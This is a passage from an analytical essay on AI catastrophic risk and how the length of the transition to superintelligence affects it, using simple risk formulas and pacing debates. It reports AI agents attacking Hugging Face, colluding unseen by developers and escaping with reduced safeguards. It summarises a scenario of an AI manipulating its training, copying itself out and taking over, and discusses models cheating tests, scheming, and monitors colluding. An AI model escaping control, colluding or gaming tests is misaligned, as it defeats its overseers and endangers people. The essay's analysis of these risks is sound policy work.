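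People also have to notice a slow change before they can correct it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of output that AI produces, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend unsupervised, and how complicated laws have become. Counting the decisions AI makes would be especially difficult, because a manager who always follows an agent's advice is still recorded as the person who decided.

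Models of the process are also at an early stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart that leads from more capable AI to its widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who cannot afford to survive. The flowchart helps show where a government could step in, for example by supporting people's incomes, but it gives no probabilities for the steps. Kulveit and colleagues report that Critch sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, but this is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

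*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values or lead them to act against their values. The study found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others. This is useful evidence about personal dependence, but it cannot show how much a tax office or a court relies on agents. A more direct test of that would be to switch the agents off for a week and see what the staff could still do.

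## Whether this period is a major risk in its own right

Suppose one official wants to spend a billion dollars protecting power stations from AI agents, because she thinks a long national blackout is quite likely in the next five years. Another wants to spend it on research into controlling superintelligence, because he thinks only superintelligence could end humanity. Both could be right, because she is talking about how likely a catastrophe is during the transition period and he is talking about whether people could recover from one. Neither has asked whether a blackout would make superintelligence more dangerous, for example by leaving a government too weak to regulate it.

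### How the three questions fit together

Let c be the chance of a catastrophe during the transition period, and u the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Let s be the chance that superintelligence later causes an existential catastrophe if the period has gone well, and s′ the same chance if there has been a catastrophe and people have recovered. The total existential risk is then

c × u + c × (1 − u) × s′ + (1 − c) × s

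The table uses invented values of 10% for c, 5% for u and 20% for s.

| What the earlier catastrophe does to the later danger | s′ | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it worse | 30% | 21.4% |
| Nothing | 20% | 20.4% |
| Makes people slightly more careful | 16% | 20.0% |
| Makes people much more careful | 10% | 19.5% |

With no chance of an early catastrophe, the total would be 20%. The catastrophe could raise or lower later risk, and this effect can therefore matter more than the chance that the catastrophe is itself permanent. Even apart from existential risk, a 10% chance of a catastrophe is a major risk by any ordinary standard. This is true even in the last row, where the catastrophe makes humanity slightly more likely to survive.

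### Superintelligence as the decisive danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what a system will aim for. Engineers usually correct such mistakes after the first accident, but if a system overpowered humanity, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

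*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* summarises the book's main story. An AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of the company and releases a virus. People desperate for a cure give Sable computing power and access to physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology until Earth is uninhabitable.

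If s is 95%, an early catastrophe that changes nothing later adds only about 0.03 percentage points to the total risk. If the catastrophe instead frightened people into stopping, and so lowered s′ to 60%, the total would fall by more than 3 points. On this view, the transition period matters mainly because it is the last chance to stop.

The argument gives reasons to think superintelligence is deadly, but it does not show that people could recover from everything that comes before it. A tyranny that used agents to make itself permanent would be an existential catastrophe even without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still call superintelligence by far the larger danger, as long as s is close to 1.

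That is the most disputed premise. The *2030* essay finds Sable unrealistic because the story depends on a sudden jump in ability. It describes today's models as having "bounded misalignment", which means that their failures at a task are still related to the task. For example, a model may cheat on a test, but it does not pretend to take the test while working on a plan of its own. If this remains true, developers can use one model to watch another without worrying that the two will conspire.

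The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fit this description, since they seem to have wanted to know how the test was scored. But hundreds of them also cooperated without their developer's knowledge. Because they were working on similar tasks, this does not show that a model told to watch them would have joined in, but it does give some reason to doubt the assumption. The essay also accepts that scheming may appear in more capable models. Bounded misalignment is therefore a good reason to doubt that s is 95%, but it gives little reason to think s is near zero.

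### Institutions that fail first

The economist Samuel Hammond worries more about what happens to governments on the way to superintelligence. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that people discuss AI's direct effects and overlook how it will change institutions. Discussions of "internet safety" in the early 2000s, for example, were about identity theft and child exploitation, but the internet's effects on politics turned out to be much larger. Carvalho likewise complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks.

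The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think free societies survive only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society, which becomes despotic, and a state too weak to protect anyone. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses this idea to argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state too much power to watch people or by making private groups more effective than the state.

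An earlier part of Hammond's series for the Foundation for American Innovation compares AI to glasses that see through walls. People could rebuild their homes with thicker walls or accept a state powerful enough to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to wear them would not last, because each person is better off with a pair whatever the others do.

Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, then describes a future in which the US government hardly changes while AI spreads. AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that audits collapse. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people turn to private arbitrators, and those who can afford it also buy private schooling and security. By the 2040s, the country is a failed state apart from scattered places that still work. Engineers in one private city then finish a superintelligence. They know the danger and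 want to switch it on anyway, and nobody is left to stop them. Hammond writes that "the order of AI risks matters", and in this scenario the danger from superintelligence grows without any single catastrophe beforehand.

Hammond presents his scenario as the default path and hopes for a better one. The scenario's weakest point is its assumption that the government barely adapts for about twenty years. His small-scale example of the process is ride-hailing. In New York, taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control passed from a public commission to private platforms. But the city regained some control in 2018, when it limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

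A failed state is also not an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count an outcome as existential only if people go extinct, can never rebuild a civilisation with a viable future, or permanently lose any real influence over their own future, perhaps while living in comfort. They add that recovery need not bring back today's institutions, so a world without the United States in its present form could still count as recovered. Hammond makes a plausible case that institutions could fail, but his argument relies on superintelligence to make the loss permanent.

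### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both stories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and computers, which changed the world over decades. Better models are only the first stage. Companies then have to build products on them, people have to start using the products, and finally firms have to reorganise their work, which takes longest. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. It took about 40 years to learn to build factories around electric power.

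Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is a confused idea. They argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power through tools. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable systems to gain power and conclude that the outcome depends entirely on the systems' aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the systems from gaining that power, using measures that engineers already use. For example, engineers can give an agent access only to the files it needs and add a circuit breaker that automatically stops it when it crosses a preset limit.

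Their 2026 writing keeps the theory but states its limits more clearly. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a speech from July, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that self-improvement would not automatically bring superintelligence. An AI might make its successor faster and cheaper, which a computer can check, but not more creative, which nobody knows how to measure. Some limits also lie outside the laboratory, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials that a new medicine may need, however clever its inventor.

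He has some evidence that adoption will be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time and failing in ways people can repair. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) partly supports him on self-improvement. It finds that growth towards infinity is harder to get than recent models suggest, because the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink towards zero. But it also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

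This position has an advantage over some earlier arguments for dealing with present harms first, because it does not depend on AI remaining weak. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's own shorter research tasks unaided. That reason for working on urgent harms no longer holds, though the advice may still be good.

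Slow diffusion protects people much less from misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the theory's account of jobs but not of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), agreeing that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. They instead base their case for safety on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

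So their answer to the first question is that a catastrophe is avoidable if governments do this work, but they admit that the US government has a poor record of doing it. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and decades of added procedures have made all of these harder to get. The weakest premise in their case is that governments will do the work. They also left military AI out of the 2025 essay because so much of it is secret, which means the theory provides no evidence that agents won't start or worsen a war.

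The Hugging Face attack is another difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their 2025 essay, that AI's risks come mainly from using it rather than developing it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model behind the attack was a research model that existed only inside the company, so slow diffusion could not have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the model escaped through weaknesses in shared infrastructure while running with reduced safeguards, which is the kind of problem that ordinary security engineering addresses. This is a fair reply about what to do, but AI companies can still be a source of danger before the rest of the economy adopts their models.

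### Problems that superintelligence would arrive too late to solve

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that some problems will arise before there is a superintelligence that people can trust, and that some solutions are possible only before then. It therefore criticises the view that everything depends on whether superintelligence has the right aims, and that humanity's other problems can wait for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve them.

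An agreement to share power is easier to reach before superintelligence exists. If two countries are racing to build it and neither knows which will win, both might sign a treaty that gives the loser a share of the benefits, because each could be the loser. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. Slow institutions also need to start early, because a parliament that takes four years to change how courts handle evidence cannot make the change in the six months after it discovers the need.

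The paper predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In its example, the last hundred years happen ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. The estimate is based on growth in AI's total research effort, which has been about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human effort. Overall research would therefore speed up enormously once AI's effort matched the human effort.

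If Narayanan is right about clinical trials and slow reorganisation, that speed is unrealistic for much of the economy, and institutions would have more time. The paper also says that fields with slow experiments would advance less, and that progress would probably be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science.

Its weaker premise is that so many problems cannot wait. A problem needs early work only if a bad decision would be hard to reverse, and either the problem will arrive before good AI advice does or a solution will no longer be available later. New weapons could meet these conditions. The paper also lists rules for owning resources in space, but these may not qualify, since governments could agree on temporary rules and ask better-informed advisers to revise them. The list of urgent problems is then shorter, but it still includes the treaty between the two racing countries.

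### A war with effects that outlast the recovery

Suppose that in 2029 the United States and China fight a war over Taiwan that kills a million people. Both countries recover from this catastrophe, and ten years later they have rebuilt their ports and are richer than before. But the two governments had let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres before the war, and after it neither trusts the other for thirty years. When both are close to superintelligence in 2036, each skips its safety tests because it is convinced that the other would use superintelligence to destroy it.

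The war could have a permanent effect because something irreversible happens before the damage has healed. If trust takes R years to return and superintelligence arrives T years after the war, the lost trust matters only if

T < R

Here T is 7 and R is 30. If superintelligence arrived forty years after the war, the inspectors might be back in time. A recoverable disaster is therefore more dangerous shortly before superintelligence than in a world that never builds it. The same reasoning applies to a blackout or a depression that leaves a government unable to enforce safety rules for a few years.

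The size of the effect depends on how likely the countries were to cooperate without the war, and on how much cooperation would have reduced the risk from superintelligence. Suppose there was a 20% chance of effective cooperation, which would have cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Losing that chance adds 2 percentage points to the risk. If the countries would never have cooperated, the war doesn't add to the risk in this way.

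Wars can also make people cooperate. Six years after the end of the Second World War, France and West Germany signed a treaty to pool their coal and steel industries, partly to make another war between them impossible. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb three years later. The thought experiment shows that a recoverable disaster can have permanent effects, but it is unclear from history whether those effects would usually be good or bad.

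### Early disasters as warnings

If agents cause a small disaster first, people may take precautions that prevent a larger one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that people who did not want to plan for something that was only "obviously about to happen" can help work out a response now that it has happened. A disaster can also reveal which safeguard failed and give a minister who wants stricter rules an example to cite.

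For a disaster to serve as a warning, people have to find out about it, trace it to AI and draw a useful lesson. Astral Codex Ten asks how many similar incidents have happened without anyone outside knowing. The lesson may also be too narrow. A company whose agents escape from a test will probably build a better test environment, which would do little to stop an agent that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

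The *2030* essay doubts that people respond to danger at a predictable speed. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow on climate change. AI could be more like climate change, with harms that are spread out, politically disputed, and gradual at first but then sudden.

### Early disasters as causes of panic

The same essay describes how a limited disaster might lead to a war:

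1. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
2. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the general public. Only AI companies and the security services can use the best ones.
3. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, and an incident or two seems to confirm them.
4. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own.
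5. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

No government in the essay's scenario wants a war at the start. The essay compares the result to the First World War, which became far longer and deadlier than any party intended. Each step is plausible, but war follows only if all of them happen. If each of the last four steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, an attack would lead to war less than 1% of the time. Even if the attack itself killed few people, that chance of war would still make it a serious risk.

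Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about bad policy than about war. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US senator introduced a bill that originally made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

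Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to respond to an AI disaster by restricting access to dangerous models, because a president can impose restrictions alone, whereas resilience needs many people to agree. They think such restrictions gain a few months at most, since openly available models are not far behind the best ones. A country that relied on restrictions and neglected its hospitals' security would be worse off when they failed. But a few months could be useful if hospitals spent them repairing their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run.

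### What followed the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that came to light around the same time are a small test of both arguments. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported within days that the attack was prompting debate about stronger guardrails. In late August, OpenAI published two technical reports on what had gone wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's admission.

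The incident seems to have worked as a warning, though part of the response may have a less flattering explanation. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed because law enforcement was investigating and would have found out. If so, we can't infer from the incident whether a company would report a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

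The precautions were also brief. By November both companies had released newer models. In October the US Army went ahead with ECHOTRIBBLE, reportedly choosing a company for a future contract. The summer's events evidently did not prevent the Army's decision, though they probably did not cause it.

Governments did not respond with the panic that the *2030* essay describes. Companies were still releasing new models in November, so the essay's second step has not happened. Kahn expected a clash over AI regulation at a G20 meeting and reported that Beijing was setting out demands on AI before a summit with the United States. Axios later reported that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the US government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Such a channel does not limit what either country builds, and they might have agreed to it anyway. It could still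 help in a crisis, when each government needs to know whether the other ordered an attack.

The response to the incidents supports a weak version of the warning argument. The incidents may have slightly reduced the later danger, because companies now know more about how their agents escape. But they are poor evidence of how people would respond to a disaster that killed thousands, which would give people stronger reasons for both caution and panic.

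These incidents were also unusually easy to respond to calmly, because the agents belonged to American companies that admitted what had happened. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. Whether an early disaster leads to precautions or to a race may therefore depend less on its death toll than on whether governments can quickly establish who was responsible.

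## How the length of the period changes the risk

A longer transition period gives agents more time to cause a catastrophe, but it also gives people more time to make superintelligence safe. Whether a delay helps depends on how dangerous the extra years are and how much safer they make superintelligence.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is exp(−hT). At 3% a year, that is 74% over ten years. If superintelligence then brings a one-time risk q of disaster, the chance of avoiding both is

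exp(−hT) × (1 − q)

Suppose that q is 20% if superintelligence arrives in five years, and that two more years of safety research would cut it to 15%.

| Hazard rate | Superintelligence after 5 years | Superintelligence after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 76% | 79% |
| 3% a year | 69% | 69% |
| 5% a year | 62% | 60% |

Waiting helps at 1% and does harm at 5%. It makes no difference when the hazard of the two extra years cancels the gain in safety:

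2h = ln(0.85 / 0.80) ≈ 0.061, so h ≈ 3%

The first five years don't affect this calculation. If superintelligence were one year away, the break-even rate for waiting two more years would still be about 3%, provided those two years reduced q by as much. The general rule is that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the hazard rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, attributes this rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

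The formula gives a long depression the same weight as human extinction. If people recover from 19 catastrophes in 20, only a twentieth of h is existential risk, and h would have to reach about 60% a year before waiting increased that risk. Someone who worries only about extinction should therefore be much more willing to wait than someone who also wants to prevent wars and blackouts. The difference shrinks if a recoverable catastrophe makes superintelligence more dangerous, as a war might by destroying trust between governments.

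### When the hazard rate changes

In reality h would not stay constant, because agents improve and defences can too. The term hT then becomes the sum of the yearly rates, and the case for waiting depends on the rates in the extra years. Here are two invented paths with the same total hazard over the first five years:

| | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 and 7 | Superintelligence after 5 years | Superintelligence after 7 years |
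|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve faster | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | 6, 7% | 69% | 64% |
| Defences catch up | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1% | 1, 1% | 69% | 72% |

Which path is more likely depends partly on what companies release while they wait. If they hold back superintelligence but keep releasing better agents, h may rise. If they also release agents more slowly, hospitals and software makers have more time to fix the flaws that each new model can find.

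Samuel Hammond, who fears that institutions will fail before superintelligence arrives, argues in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the months between model releases used to give society time to adapt. He expects fully automated AI research to eliminate those gaps, and improvements that used to take three to six months could then come every day. If most of the danger comes with each new generation of agents, spreading the same generations over more years would add little risk.

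Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people's choices change the risk of disaster from building AI, so it is unlike rolling dice with fixed odds. Those choices affect both h and q, so nobody can look up either number.

### Forecasts of how long the period will last

After METR published a study of Anthropic in November 2026, many forecasters began to expect superintelligence sooner. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones, so outsiders cannot properly check the result.

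Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such an AI would not yet be superintelligent, but it could build its own successors. The table also includes two dates from *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an analysis by Fist and Khan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

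| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 |
| OpenAI, cited by Fist and Khan | "True automated researcher" | March 2028 (a target) |
| METR, cited by Fist and Khan | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

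Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their forecasts have also moved so far in three months that they could easily move back. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed. At that time, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report.

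Naam doubts that tidy tests reflect real work. He points out that the length of the research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. But Naam accepts that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. That would take a little over two years if each doubling took four months, and seven years if each took a year.

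These sources suggest the period could last anywhere from about a year to well over five. A shorter period leaves less time for an early catastrophe, so q makes up more of the total risk. If h is 3% a year, the risk of an early catastrophe is 3% over one year and 16% over six.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. Models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can teach researchers much more, and he believes an extra year or two to use those lessons could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, that extra time would lower q. He also fears that a swarm of agents could soon build an internet-wide botnet, which is a reason to lower h as well.

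In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A company can do only the first of these alone. On 30 November he added an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes its main features, including government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build a more advanced one. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, compared with the daily improvements that Hammond expects without limits.

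Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called this substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If safety improved at the rate in the worked example, six weeks would cut q by about 0.3 percentage points. The delay is therefore more useful as evidence that a leading company can wait than as protection. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors do not seem to have been very concerned about the delay.

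In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that audits will constrain a company that wants to game them. He also says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A permanent ban would remove the risk from superintelligence (q) but leave the yearly risk of a catastrophe from weaker agents (h). If h stayed at 1%, there would be an even chance of a catastrophe within 69 years. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should still prefer the ban, especially as humanity could recover from most catastrophes. The ban is harder to justify for someone who puts q at 20% and expects safety research to lower it.

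### The Institute for Progress and the objection about rivals

More than 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed a letter in summer 2026 asking the government to prepare for a deliberate slowdown. Fist and Khan take the letter seriously but doubt that automated research will necessarily speed up progress much. They argue that computing power may run short, extra research may bring smaller gains, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to messier work. They noted in August that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. METR's later findings weaken this doubt, though the redactions make it hard to say by how much.

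They also worry that frightened politicians would slow AI in a harmful way, for example by banning new data centres, which would also hold back medical research. They would rather define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company reached the point of doing such research, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defence against attacks, and wider use of existing AI. This could lower both h and q without slowing overall AI progress. But wider use of unreliable agents could also raise h, so the effect depends on where the resources go.

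In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend preparations that cost little or would be useful even if automated research proved harmless. They also want to extend the US lead over China to leave more time for managing the risks. A reader objected that this could require the acceleration they want to be able to limit.

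Rivals are the most serious practical problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI companies that progress may have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground. In the worked example with h at 1%, if the leading company waits two years while a less careful rival, with a q of 25%, finishes after one, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 71%, compared with 76% if the leader had not waited.

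Amodei wants to slow China at the same time by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would itself slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to exploit. Its forecasters think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon. If so, the United States would gain less from racing ahead than it seems.

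The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he argues that the danger is now so great that a company would gain by stopping alone, and that its stopping would make it easier for others to follow. His argument works only if the company's leaders believe that q is high and that their own restraint would lower it.

An international slowdown looked unlikely in autumn 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic, but says political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Until then, the United States might manage a delay shorter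 than its lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies would still have to agree among themselves, because their leads over one another are shorter.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or give them 1,400 years, it increases their life expectancy when

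(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any q below about 97%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay that makes AI safer, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting hardly reduces the risk. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's point that researchers learn more from advanced models also supports a late pause. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

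His case for hurrying depends mostly on ordinary deaths. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. Adding the worked example's 1% catastrophe rate gives 3.5%, just above the break-even rate. Waiting then slightly lowers a living person's chance of surviving until superintelligence and through its arrival, from 67.2% to 66.5%. Without ordinary deaths, waiting raises the chance of avoiding both disasters from 76% to 79%.

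Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, however, so for someone who also cares about future generations, the 2.5% no longer counts and a longer delay makes sense. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and an earlier paper of his shows that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is older than most of the people who would lose years of life to a delay.

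Selfish developers may also launch AGI earlier than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that an existential risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Safer techniques might therefore not always reduce the risk, because such people might decide to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

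### Lowering the hazard rate directly

Greater resilience can also make the transition period safer without changing its length, and it makes delay less dangerous. In the worked example, reducing h from 5% to 2% raises the chance of avoiding both disasters from 62% to 72%, even if superintelligence still arrives in five years. With h at 2%, waiting two more years raises that chance to 74%, whereas with h at 5% the same wait lowered it.

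The hazard from one channel is roughly

h = a × p

where a is the number of serious incidents a year and p is the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. For example, if agents seriously attack a country's power grid once every five years and one attack in ten causes a catastrophe, h is 2%. Halving both numbers reduces it to 0.5%.

Repairing software lowers a. Fist and Khan mention early-access schemes that give defenders a new model before attackers can use it. Limiting agents' permissions also lowers a. An agent that can read a power station's records but cannot operate its switches will not cause a blackout by mistake, though someone who steals an engineer's password could still cause one.

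Reserves lower p. A grid operator with spare transformers can restore power in weeks instead of waiting a year or more for new ones, and a bank with plenty of cash can survive a sudden wave of withdrawals. Trading halts can similarly help markets survive a sudden wave of selling. These measures work whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an escaped agent, so governments do not have to predict which will come first.

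Resilience measures cost money even in years without a disaster, which makes them easy to cut. They are also much weaker against engineered biological viruses. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but Fist and Khan warn that people may be unable to develop or distribute protection against a new virus in time. Restricting what models will help with, or delaying the most capable ones, may therefore do more than resilience to reduce the risk from engineered viruses.

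Resilience measures also differ in how long they take. A utility can restrict its agents' permissions within a week, but it may need four years to replace old control systems. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, only the quick measures will have had time to lower h.
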